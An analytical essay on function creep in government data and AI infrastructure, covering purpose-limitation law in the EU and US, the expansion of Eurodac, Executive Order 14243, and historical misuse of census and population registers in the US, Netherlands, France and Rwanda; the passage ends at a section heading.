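# Function creep in government data and AI infrastructure: which safeguards held

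## What function creep is and how to tell whether a safeguard held

In 2000 Denmark set up a police DNA database for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Within months a local force was using it to catch burglars, and in 2005 the Danish parliament changed the rules to let police enter burglars in the database by name, as Bøge and Lauritsen recount in *Reassembling surveillance creep*.

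Function creep is a change in how a system is used that departs from its accepted purpose and that people can contest for that reason. Governments are an obvious place to look for it because they hold records that people had little choice about giving, such as census returns, hospital files and fingerprints taken at a border post. The custodian is the body that holds the data or runs the system and decides who gets access. The receiving agency is the police, immigration, intelligence or military body that wants the data for something else. Safeguards are the legal, technical or contractual measures meant to keep a system to its stated purpose.

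### Koops's definition

Scholars used the term "function creep" loosely for years. In *It all happened so slowly*, a study of the Norwegian DNA database, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) used it to mean changes in how a technology is used, especially added uses. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, applies it to companies that turn criminal court records into background checks for profit. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) found hundreds of publications a year that used the term and none that analysed it. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

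A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is usually much less than what it can do. The Danish database could compare any DNA profile with any other. But six years of political debate had defined a particular purpose for it, and no one had mentioned burglary in that debate.

"Imperceptibly" modifies "transformative", so people may see every step and still miss that the steps add up to a different system. On the island of Bornholm, where the Danish change began, the police had a burglary problem and a new laboratory technique that could read DNA from saliva on a cigarette butt. The law barred them from registering known burglars but let them register unidentified traces from any crime scene, so they collected butts and soft-drink bottles from burgled houses and sent in the profiles. When they later charged a burglary suspect, they compared that person's blood sample with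 the database but did not store it. No single step broke a rule, but Bøge and Lauritsen report that by 2004 unidentified burglary traces far outnumbered all the other profiles in the database combined.

The last part of the definition, contestability, follows from the second. If nobody acknowledged that the system was becoming something else, nobody had to justify the change, so a critic can fairly ask for a justification now. A contestable change may still be a good one.

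Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that the idea of function creep presumes someone has the authority to say what a system is for, and that algorithmic systems change use so routinely that creep is their normal condition. This is a serious problem when the stated purpose is vague. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) gives an example from online advertising, "Protect Google, our users, and the public", and it is hard to think of a use that would depart from that. Government systems usually have something more definite to measure against, such as a statute, a consent form or a minister's promise.

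The other difficulty is that governments often change a system's purpose openly. Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, is used mainly to decide which member state must handle an asylum claim. A 2013 regulation let national police and Europol, the EU's police agency, consult the fingerprints under set conditions, according to EU Migration Law Blog's *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database*. New rules have applied since 12 June 2026. *The new Eurodac is coming into force* (2026), a notice from UODO, the Polish data protection authority, describes a broader tool for migration and asylum policy. The European Policy Centre (2025) expected the system to become the "operational backbone" of EU migration management. The new law's full title, which heads the summary in the European Parliament's *Eurodac Regulation*, openly mentions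 requests from police and Europol.

A new use of government data counts as function creep if it departs from the accepted purpose and there are grounds to contest it, whether or not anyone noticed at the time. A strict reading of Koops would exclude a new purpose that a parliament openly debated, because open debate is what critics of creep ask for. That reading is too narrow for government data, since an open vote in 2013 did nothing for someone whose fingerprints were entered under the earlier rules.

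### What function creep is not

Ordinary innovation also gives systems new functions. The abstract of an earlier version of Koops's paper, reprinted in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, says that creep differs because it is not acknowledged as a change in kind and passes for a change in degree. Using the Danish database on a new class of suspects was a change in kind, whereas a faster matching program for the same crimes would have been an improvement.

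Lawful secondary use overlaps with function creep and is easily confused with it. European law's purpose limitation rule bars the use of data for a purpose incompatible with the one stated at collection, but it allows some reuse. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) lists scientific research, statistics and fresh consent as accepted grounds for going beyond the original purpose. A researcher who counts hospital admissions by region under such a rule is using the data as the system's terms allowed from the start. But legality alone does not rule out function creep, since the Bornholm police also stayed within the law.

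A dual-use system has two declared purposes from the beginning. If a government announces a satellite programme for both crop forecasts and border patrols, using it for border patrols is not function creep, even if people dislike it. The distinction is harder to draw with AI. Kornweitz points out that face recognition and similar systems are built for repurposing, so their operators may be tempted to defend a new use by saying the system could always do it. But a system's capabilities are a poor guide to what the public accepted, so the test is whether the mandate included the second use before data collection began.

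In unauthorised access, the rules stay the same and someone breaks them, as when a clerk looks up a neighbour or a thief copies a file. Some of the literature includes this in function creep. Dekkers, writing on Dutch migration control, uses a definition that covers "unintended or unauthorized" purposes. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Encryption stops a thief but not a custodian who holds the key and has a lawful order to use it.

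A system can also change for the worse while its purpose stays the same. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses "drift" for a welfare system that keeps its overall role but relies increasingly on one way of performing it. Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, describes surveillance powers that legislators first limited strictly, then loosened the limits on the grounds that they made the powers ineffective. Such a rollback can make function creep easier, though it is not function creep itself.

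### How a system changes use

The simplest route to function creep is a general access power, a law that lets an agency demand any relevant data, regardless of who holds them or why they were collected. Police in Singapore had such a power, and it covered data from TraceTogether, the state's contact-tracing app. Where such a power exists, a custodian's promise about how data will be used protects them only as far as the statute behind it does.

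A new law can open a single system to new uses, as happened with Eurodac. In the United States, prescription databases began as tools for prescribers, and state laws later gave police access to them. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* observes that the data stayed the same and only the political will to redirect them changed.

Public bodies can also arrange access to each other's data. A written data-sharing agreement specifies which data will be shared, with whom and on what conditions. By 2004 Danish police were routinely exchanging DNA profiles with other European forces, and held perhaps a couple of hundred from unsolved crimes abroad. In 2005 seven countries agreed on a treaty in Prüm, Germany, to link such databases, and in 2008 important parts became EU law.

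A change of custodian or contractor can put people in danger even when no data move and, strictly speaking, no function creep occurs. The UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with the data-analysis firm Palantir to streamline its logistics. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. Kornweitz reports that Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared reprisals from the Assad government because the firm's ties to US intelligence made them look like informants.

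Protections that cover only microdata, the records about individual people, do not restrict the release of tables about small areas. A statistics office can keep every census form confidential and still publish counts showing that nearly all the members of a minority in a city live on the same few streets. An agency looking for those people could use the counts to decide where to search, even without names.

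The newest form of function creep involves derived models, AI models trained on a dataset, which others can copy and use after access to the data has ended. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) describe a hypothetical university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric disorders from patients' voices, using anonymised recordings that the patients volunteered for research. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its telephone line. European data protection law applies when the insurer scores a particular caller, but applicants who refuse consent might not get a policy. The law does not prevent the sale, because an anonymous model is not personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a rule that would allow people to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the data was originally collected.

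The Danish burglary case began by none of these routes. The police already had the database, and they found a gap in the rule.

### Safeguards and how to score them

A legal safeguard is a rule, such as the Danish ban on registering known burglars. A technical safeguard restricts what the system will do. For example, under the Prüm scheme a foreign police force can submit a DNA profile and get back "hit" or "no hit" without access to the whole database. A contractual safeguard might be a clause that forbids a supplier from using a health service's records for any other client.

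Safeguards depend on one another. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents in China that splits up the information needed to trace an agent's owner and requires legal process to recombine it. The paper concedes that no protocol can prevent tracing from expanding if the law widens the grounds for it.

A safeguard held if it blocked or limited an actual request for data before the receiving agency used the data. Five outcomes are possible.

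- Prevented: the agency sought the data and did not get them for the new use.
- Narrowed: the agency got fewer records than it sought, or got them for fewer purposes or under stricter conditions, before any use.
- Reversed after the fact: the agency used the data, and a court, legislature or custodian later put a stop to it. This does not count as holding. A deletion order cannot undo an arrest.
- Failed: the new use went ahead and the safeguard made no material difference.
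- Never tested: no request is on record. A promise that nobody has challenged belongs here, however strict its wording.

Only the first two count as held, and even those verdicts need a date. The Danish ban kept burglars' own profiles out of the database while the police worked with anonymous traces, which narrowed the new use for about four years until parliament removed the ban.

The reason a system stayed limited also matters. The Prüm network was due by August 2011 but was still only partly working five years later. It was delayed by incompatible software, mismatched DNA profiles and governments that lacked a majority for the necessary laws. None of these obstacles was meant to protect anyone, and one like incompatible software disappears once someone pays to replace it.

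### Why the cases give no failure rate

Custodians seldom record the requests they refuse. A police officer who phones a statistics office for data, is refused and gives up probably leaves no file for a historian to find, whereas if the office agrees and a newspaper finds out, there will be articles and perhaps a parliamentary inquiry or a court judgment. This skews the known cases towards failure. There is also some bias towards success, because disclosures that never leak are missing too, and custodians who win public fights have good reason to talk about them. Nobody knows whether the known cases overstate or understate failure overall.

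The number of publications that discuss or warn of function creep doesn't show how often it happened. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance* (Comer, Donelle and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 226 publications from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Function creep was one of its five main themes, but only 24 of the 147 peer-reviewed items were empirical studies. *An investigation of media reports of digital surveillance* counted 264 press reports with warnings that pandemic surveillance could lead to function creep. Journalists asked, for instance, why Moscow meant to keep quarantine-tracking data for a year.

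The cases can show how a particular safeguard failed or what made it hold, but a failure rate calculated from them would be meaningless.

### The case for reuse, and the loaded word

Some reuse is clearly worthwhile. The first burglar the Bornholm police caught through the database eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft, and the exchange of profiles between countries linked a Danish man to a murder in Norway. A benefits office that checks its rolls against tax records can find claims it should not be paying. When two offices need the same information, collecting it once means that people have one less form to fill in and the state has one less database to protect.

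Public health also depends on reusing data. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* says that using phone records to promote health is function creep, and that ethical concerns usually arise when the new use is less benign than the old, often in a shift from care to control. Reuse can even expose harm. Kornweitz cites researchers who repurposed a medical risk-scoring system to show that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it used spending on care to measure need. Overly strict rules would prevent some of this beneficial reuse. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* warns that if stated purposes are too specific, no new use may ever count as compatible.

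If so much reuse is good, calling it "creep" seems to prejudge it. Bøge and Lauritsen avoid this by using the word neutrally, for any spread of a surveillance technology that changes its purpose. Koops accepts that the term is pejorative but defends it, because people who use it in an argument draw attention to a change in kind that looks like more of the same, and call for a debate that has not taken place. Koops holds that those who run the system should then either argue that the change fits what the system is supposed to do or take steps to make it more acceptable.

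The reply works well for Denmark, where parliament considered burglary cases only after the practice had been routine for years. It works less well where a legislature debated the change beforehand, because calling that change function creep adds little except disapproval. In both situations the debate needs criteria, and *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* suggests some in a test for judges. A court would look at the original legal basis, the nature of the new use, the statutory authority for it, the limits on access and retention, the effect on people's rights, and who oversees it. A warrant for one record in a murder inquiry could pass that test easily, but a standing feed of everyone's records to the same police force would be much harder to justify.

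## What the written rules permit: purpose limits and their exceptions

European and American law both start from the principle that a public body should use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for, and both specify exceptions. When police or immigration officers ask for data, the exceptions usually matter more than the principle.

### The European rule and the way around it

The main European text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). Its purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), requires data to be collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. Later use for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics counts as compatible with those purposes if the custodian takes precautions, such as replacing names with codes.

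For other new uses, Article 6(4) sets a compatibility test. The custodian has to consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards exist. According to Data Protection Hub's *Principles Relating to Processing*, a lawyer's commentary, the deciding factor is whether people should reasonably have expected the new use at the time of collection. If a city's schools hold pupils' home addresses, using them to plan bus routes would easily pass the test, but giving them to an immigration office to find the parents would probably fail.

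The test applies only if the custodian has neither consent nor a suitable law to rely on. Article 6(4) exempts a new use based on EU or national law, if that law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the aims listed in Article 23. These include national security, defence, public security, the investigation of crime and "other important objectives of general public interest". If a valid statute orders schools to answer the immigration office's requests for data, the schools do not have to consider what parents expected. A court can still review whether the statute is proportionate, but only if somebody brings a case.

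Article 23 also lets legislators restrict people's rights, including the right to be told about a new use, for the same aims. According to the regulation's preamble, such a law need not be an act of parliament if the national constitution doesn't require one, so in some countries a decree may be enough. But under Article 6, a law that gives a public body its task can also specify who may receive the data and for what purposes, so a legislature can set a tighter limit than the general rule.

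Once the police have the data, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. The EU adopted both in 2016, and the directive covers police, prosecutors and other criminal justice bodies. Article 4(2) allows them to reuse data for another law-enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. It does not include the GDPR's five-factor test or mention what the person expected. Police could therefore take a phone number that a witness gave in a robbery inquiry and use it in a drugs investigation. This makes safeguards most important at the first transfer, when the civilian custodian gives the data to the police.

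### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes it as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal would amend Article 5(1)(b) so that research, archiving and statistics count as compatible with the original purpose, whatever the result of the Article 6(4) test.

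The European digital rights network EDRi (2026) argues that the amendments together would weaken purpose limitation by making it easier for custodians to present reuse as AI development or scientific research. The change to Article 5(1)(b) is fairly small on its own, since the present text already favours research. A looser definition of "scientific research" would have mattered more. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, dropped the proposed definition and a change to the definition of personal data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still called on lawmakers to reject the whole package, partly because the provisions on AI development remained unresolved.

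None of this was law in April 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) went to national delegations with another compromise text. The proposal would leave police access to records largely unchanged. It does not amend Article 23, and the February draft from the Council of the European Union (2026) does not include the Law Enforcement Directive in its list of laws to be amended. The Omnibus would have more effect on who may train a derived model on public records than on whether the police can demand the records.

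### The American statutes

The US Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that federal agencies retrieve by a person's name or number. An agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies. The Act generally protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it leaves out many of the people immigration officers are looking for.

The broadest exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The wording resembles the European test, but the agency applies it in advance to a whole class of disclosures. The agency publishes a system of records notice, which describes a database and its routine uses, and allows 30 days for public comment on any new use. It must inform Congress and the White House budget office of significant changes but doesn't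 need their approval. Many notices include a routine use that lets the agency report signs of a legal violation to whichever agency enforces that law. A judge can find that a routine use is incompatible with the original purpose, but the agency may have already shared the records by then.

The law-enforcement exception doesn't require a notice. The head of the receiving agency writes to the custodian, specifying which part of the record it wants and the lawful enforcement activity it is for. That activity can be civil or criminal, so deportation proceedings can qualify. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so the custodian may refuse unless another law compels it to disclose.

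Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988 to regulate agencies that compare whole databases. To match records to check eligibility for benefits or recover debts, agencies need a written agreement stating the purpose, legal authority and expected savings. A board of senior officials at each agency must approve it. Before cutting anyone's benefits, the agency must normally verify the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it. These rules protect people from decisions based on bad matches, but the Act's scope is narrow. It exempts some matches that law-enforcement agencies run when investigating named people. A match run only to find people to deport also seems to fall outside the Act's definition, which covers benefits, debts and federal personnel records.

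Health records have their own rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It covers most hospitals and doctors, as well as health insurers and public programmes such as Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes. They may give records to the police without the patient's consent in listed situations, such as under a court order or warrant. They may also do so in response to an administrative request, which no judge has to sign, if it is specific and limited, the information is relevant to a lawful inquiry, and anonymised data would not do. To help police locate a suspect or missing person, they may share a short list of details, including name, address and date of treatment, but not DNA or dental records.

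HIPAA therefore protects patients from casual requests better than from official ones. It also doesn't govern what a police force does with a record after obtaining it, because a police force is not a health provider or insurer.

### Executive Order 14243

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directs agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and systems so that they can find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that impeded sharing and to report which regulations on data access, including system of records notices, should change. The order also calls for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by contractors.

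An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one repeatedly includes the phrase "consistent with law". The Privacy Act, the matching rules and HIPAA stayed in force. But much of what keeps data apart in practice is guidance and published notices, which the executive branch wrote and can change. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a person who objects to a transfer has to show that it breaches another law.

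The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the order as a way to stop waste and fraud through data transparency. This argument has some merit, because an unemployment office cannot easily spot a person claiming in two states if it sees only one state's payments, and the order gives the Labor Department access to all unemployment data. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, replies that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy. The order doesn't mention immigration. POGO's objection is persuasive mainly because records that one agency has gathered to look for fraud can later be shared under the same routine-use and law-enforcement exceptions as any others, and there are now more of them in one place.

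Agencies soon used the order. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture cited it when telling states to hand over records on people who had applied for or received food aid, and a group of states sued. The work was still going on more than a year later, when Robles (2026) reported on the Commerce Department in *Inside Commerce efforts to break data siloes and improve integrity*. Commerce includes the Census Bureau, whose individual returns have stronger protection under Title 13 of the US Code.

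A later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump signed it. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a House bill from December, would write it into statute.

### Eurodac: from one purpose to ten

Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, is a case in which a new use did need legislation. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (Council of the European Union, 2000) set it up to help apply the Dublin Convention, which determined which country handled an asylum claim. Article 1(3) allowed data processing in Eurodac "only for the purposes" set out in one paragraph of that convention. The central database held fingerprints, sex, a reference number and some dates and places, but no names. If a country recognised someone as a refugee, the system blocked that person's data and reported no match to anyone who searched for them. The rules applied from 15 January 2003, according to Statewatch,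 a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) gave police access to Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, and its preamble called this "a change of the original purpose". Police had to be investigating a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime and have reasonable grounds to think that a search would substantially help. They could search only with fingerprints, and only after national databases, other countries' police databases and, where the rules allowed it, the EU's visa database had failed to identify the person. A separate verifying authority checked each request, although in an emergency it could do so afterwards.

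The case for access was serious. A fingerprint may be the only evidence at a murder scene, and a search can identify a victim as well as a suspect. But the lawmakers also wrote that the conditions were strict because Eurodac holds data on people whom nobody presumes to have committed a serious crime.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) went much further, expanding the list of purposes to include general support for the asylum system (Peers, 2024). The list now has ten entries, including controlling irregular immigration, protecting children, producing statistics and supporting the EU's visa and travel-authorisation systems.

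| | 2000 rules | 2013 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Applying the Dublin Convention | Dublin system, plus police searches | Ten listed purposes |
| Minimum age for biometrics | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| People found staying illegally | Compared, then erased | Compared, not stored | Stored for five years |
| Police searches | None | Fingerprints only, if other databases fail to identify the person | Fingerprints, faces, names or document details; a match elsewhere is no bar |
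| Recognised refugees' data | Blocked | Open to police for three years, then blocked | Open to police until erased |

The last row shows how a safeguard can be weakened. Under the 2013 rules, police lost access to a refugee's fingerprints three years after protection was granted, according to EU Migration Law Blog. The 2024 text has no such cut-off, but it keeps independent verification, the limit to serious crime and the ban on searches without a specific case.

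In 2024 lawmakers also reworded the preamble, so that what it had called a change of the original purpose in 2013 became "a further development to the original purpose." This is close to what Koops describes as creep, a change in kind that passes for a change in degree, and it appears in the text of a law that a parliament debated.

### Three ways to draft a limit

These laws use three kinds of drafting, which differ in what a later government can do without going back to the legislature.

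Function creep has the most room when the law states a broad purpose and leaves its exceptions open. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an administration can publish a new routine use and start disclosing records after about a month, unless a court stops it. It can also withdraw guidance that made its own staff cautious. Under the GDPR, a European government needs a law to permit the new use, but an existing general access power may be enough. The only remaining question is then whether using that power is necessary and proportionate. Broad drafting lets officials respond to a new kind of fraud or an epidemic without waiting for a parliament, and nobody in 1974 could have listed every sensible use of a federal database. But the people who want the new use often decide whether it is compatible with the original purpose.

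A ban with listed exceptions is stricter. Eurodac has had one since 2013, section 6103 of the US tax code works this way for tax returns, and the European Health Data Space, a 2025 law on reusing medical records, lists the purposes it allows. A later government cannot add to such a list on its own, but it can use the existing items as much as their wording permits. For example, the 2024 Eurodac regulation bans giving data to countries outside the system, to protect the right to asylum, but allows transfers in individual cases to help identify someone a member state wants to return, provided nobody reveals that the person applied for asylum. A government that decided to deport many more people could make many more of these transfers under the same text.

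Who controls the list of exceptions also matters. The US health department can change HIPAA's exceptions for the police through rulemaking, even though they look like a closed list, because they are in a regulation it wrote under powers from Congress. Rulemaking requires public comment and risks a lawsuit, but it does not need a vote in Congress.

Under a flat ban, a later government cannot lawfully use the protected records until the legislature acts. Title 13 comes close to this for individual census returns, though it leaves the government free to use published tables. The original Eurodac rule was a flat ban on police use. Even a detective who had a killer's fingerprint and good reason to think the killer had claimed asylum could not search the database. Cases like that create pressure for repeal, and a flat ban has no exceptions to relieve it.

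The regulations do not record any police request refused under the 2000 rule, so on this evidence the rule counts as never tested. It did delay police access to Eurodac. The Commission outlined such access in November 2005, lawmakers adopted it in June 2013, and the old rules stayed in force until July 2015.

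## Archives: census and population registers

In 1929 Congress almost completely banned the use of US census answers for anything but statistics. Only sworn Census Bureau employees could read an individual return, and nobody could use an answer to harm the person it described. Over the next thirteen years, the bureau refused FBI requests for information, the Army used census tables to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and Congress suspended the ban.

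*Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009) describes how the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer traced some of the Census Bureau's wartime disclosures. They found nothing about them in the bureau's own archived records, so they turned to those of its parent, the Commerce Department, where letters to and from other departments had to pass through the chief clerk's office. They think the clerk's files are incomplete, so the disclosures they list are a minimum.

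### How the ban held, and how it ended

Before 1929, people who answered the census had little more than a promise of confidentiality. In his proclamation for the 1910 census, President Taft said that it had nothing to do with "army or jury service", but the confidentiality clause in the census law covered only businesses. During the First World War, officials argued that a proclamation did not have the force of law, and they used individual returns to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft.

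The 1929 law also protected individuals. The Women's Bureau, part of the Labor Department, wanted the names, addresses and occupations of women living in Rochester, New York. In 1930 the Attorney General confirmed that the Census Bureau could refuse. This counts as prevented function creep, although the stakes were low.

*Discussion*, a 2006 article by Anderson and Seltzer, cites a memo in which the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained of numerous absolute refusals from the Census Bureau, including one about a Japanese American under investigation. Hoover had no reason to flatter the bureau, so his complaint is good evidence that the ban was working. In late 1939 the Justice Department drafted a bill to open individual returns to the FBI and to Army and Navy intelligence. The bill would have discouraged people from answering the 1940 census, and 1940 was an election year. The census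 director, William Lane Austin, opposed the bill, and the administration dropped it early in 1940, so this case also counts as prevented.

Neither reason still applied by 1941, because the public had filled in its forms and Roosevelt had won re-election. The administration forced Austin to retire, and his successor, J. C. Capt, was working to repeal the ban within days of taking over. A bill passed the Senate that August but stalled in the House. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December, Capt asked for an executive order instead. When that failed, he arranged an amendment to the Second War Powers bill, which became law on 27 March 1942.

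In January 1942, before the law permitted it, Capt told an advisory committee that if the defence authorities wanted names, he would give them further means of checking individuals. Austin and Capt worked under the same statute, so for those fifteen months or so its strength as a safeguard depended heavily on who ran the bureau.

### What the tables did

The Army could plan the removal of Japanese Americans without names. *Before Pearl Harbor* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2023) quotes a November 1941 memo in which John Franklin Carter, a presidential adviser, asked for census figures on people of Japanese descent "right down to counties". The Census Bureau issued its first special release on Japanese Americans two days after Pearl Harbor. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that the bureau gave the military counts by census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood,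 in January 1942. It also reports that the bureau supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. In late February the bureau sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removals.

The War Department's *Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast* (1943), the Army's own account, lists twelve statistical bulletins that the Army drew from special census tabulations for the agencies involved. The 1940 census had counted 112,985 people of Japanese ancestry in California, Oregon, Washington and Arizona, nearly two-thirds of them born in the United States. Several of the bulletins gave the number of Japanese residents and family heads in each minor civil division, such as a township. Some of the figures were very small. The table for Greenlee County, Arizona, shows one Japanese resident, a noncitizen and head of a family, whom anyone who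 knew the county could have named.

Seltzer and Anderson call such tables mesodata, counts for areas small enough to guide people working on the ground. Kenneth Prewitt, a former census director, told LAist that the wartime figures identified no individual but showed which blocks to go to (*Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*). In 2000, Prewitt had apologised for their release.

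The removals would probably have gone ahead without the census data. Carter complained in his memo that each district was already compiling its own figures, which took "a terrible lot of work", so the census mainly saved time and effort. Without it, the operation might have been slower and less complete, leaving some people in their homes for longer. The military case for the removals was not strong. Hoover thought that nobody had justified them on security grounds, and in the 1980s Congress and the courts repudiated them.

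The confidentiality law was still in force when the bureau supplied the tract counts, but it covered only individual returns, so it failed on the five-step scale.

### What the names did

Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act let the Secretary of Commerce give any of the department's records to any federal agency whose head requested them in writing for use in the war. An executive order in May 1942 added some oversight by requiring agencies to send the Budget Bureau a copy of any request for information "of a statistical character". The rule did not cover requests for names in criminal investigations, which most needed oversight, because they were not statistical.

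On 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the Census Bureau, on behalf of the Secret Service, for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau handed over the information in seven days, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, and the list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* (2007). The stated reason was a threat to Roosevelt by a man who had reportedly told another passenger on a train to the Manzanar internment camp in California that they ought to have the guts to kill the president. But he had made the remark 17 months before the request, on the other side of the country, and had since entered a mental hospital with schizophrenia.

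The discovery, announced in March 2007, ended a long argument over whether the Census Bureau had released names. The bureau had denied it for decades, and in 2006 the statistician Hermann Habermann wrote that some of the theories about secretly pulled records "strain the limits of possibility". Anderson and Seltzer replied that the question was still open. A year later they had the memos bearing Capt's initials, and Prewitt called the evidence convincing.

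Seltzer thought the seven-day turnaround suggested a well-established route for such requests, but the bureau might have hurried because the request was small and concerned the president's safety. The papers mention five later requests from the FBI and other law-enforcement or surveillance agencies, none of them about Japanese Americans. They do not show that the bureau released names on the West Coast, and in 2007 it was unclear whether the Secret Service had put anyone on the list under surveillance.

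Lists of names and statistical tables cause different kinds of harm. The block maps exposed a whole community, and they were enough for the Army because its orders applied to everyone of Japanese ancestry and neighbours could easily point people out. A list of names can lead an investigator to one person's home in a city where few members of the group live, and it can also show who is missing. At a Senate hearing in March 1942, Senator Warren Austin suggested that the Army compare its list of evacuees with the names and addresses in the census. In this case the tables caused much more harm, since the Army used them in removing more than 110,000 people.

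Most of the disclosures Anderson and Seltzer documented were about businesses, and many were easy to justify. The War Production Board needed to know what factories could make, and the Treasury wanted shops' addresses to send them war bond posters. Agencies made at least 31 requests in 96 days in 1942. Of nine episodes they traced, only one ended without disclosure. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, withdrew its request after the Commerce Department warned that the industry might object, because a trade association had collected some of the figures privately.

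The 1929 ban did not protect the 79 people in Washington because Congress had lawfully suspended it through Section 1402. That section lapsed at the end of March 1947, and the ban came back into force.

### Registers in the Netherlands, France and Rwanda

A census describes a population on a single day, while a population register tracks each resident over time and keeps a current address. This makes a register more useful for local administration but also more dangerous if misused. Dutch officials had built a comprehensive register before the German invasion of 1940. H. W. Methorst, who headed the national statistics office, wrote in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify local administration and help social research. The register also recorded religion, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor at the registration office, had used it to create special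 registers of Jews and Gypsies. These registers and the related identity cards helped the occupiers find people to deport.

Seltzer and Anderson report that 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. They regard the population register as an important reason for the higher Dutch death rate. The German official in charge of administration and justice in the occupied Netherlands stressed the register's role at the time, and the historian Bob Moore did so decades later. The best evidence is that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think this was because the refugees avoided registration.

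Historians disagree about how much of the gap between countries the register explains. The Netherlands had a German civilian government in which the SS was powerful, whereas the German army ran Belgium. France had an unoccupied zone until November 1942 and borders with Spain and Switzerland. Survival also varied considerably between Dutch towns, although they all kept the same kind of register. People who had already fled the Nazis once may have been quicker to hide, which could also explain the refugee comparison. The register very likely made arrests faster and more complete, but national death rates cannot show by how much.

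The Dutch register failed on the five-step scale, whatever its share of the deaths. Its rules did nothing to stop the occupiers, and the official in charge of it worked for them. After the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the register and the census and deliberately kept the register decentralised.

Seltzer and Anderson describe René Carmille, who ran France's wartime statistical service, as taking advantage of the occupation to propose large new data collections, which put vulnerable people at further risk. They attribute this to professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism, not ideology. France is often presented as the opposite case, because a widely repeated account credits Carmille with stalling the work so that the service's punched cards never produced usable lists of Jews. Carmille did work with the Resistance, and died in the Dachau concentration camp in 1945.

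Both accounts could be partly true, since Carmille might have built the system eagerly and later obstructed its worst use. It is hard to tell from an archive whether a tabulation was late because of sabotage or a shortage of machines. In any case, the Paris police made arrests using their own card index, compiled from a separate registration of Jews in 1940. If Carmille did obstruct the work, his courage, rather than any rule, limited the use of the punched cards. Otherwise, France had no working safeguard either.

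Rwanda's population register kept recording ethnicity long after the policy behind it had ended. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration used the register to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi, while it favoured the Tutsi. The administration switched its support to the Hutu in 1959, but local offices were still sending monthly counts and annual lists of residents by ethnicity to the capital when the genocide of the Tutsi began in 1994. The register failed in the same way as the Dutch one, because the killers used information from it to plan and carry out their attacks.

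### Title 13 since the war

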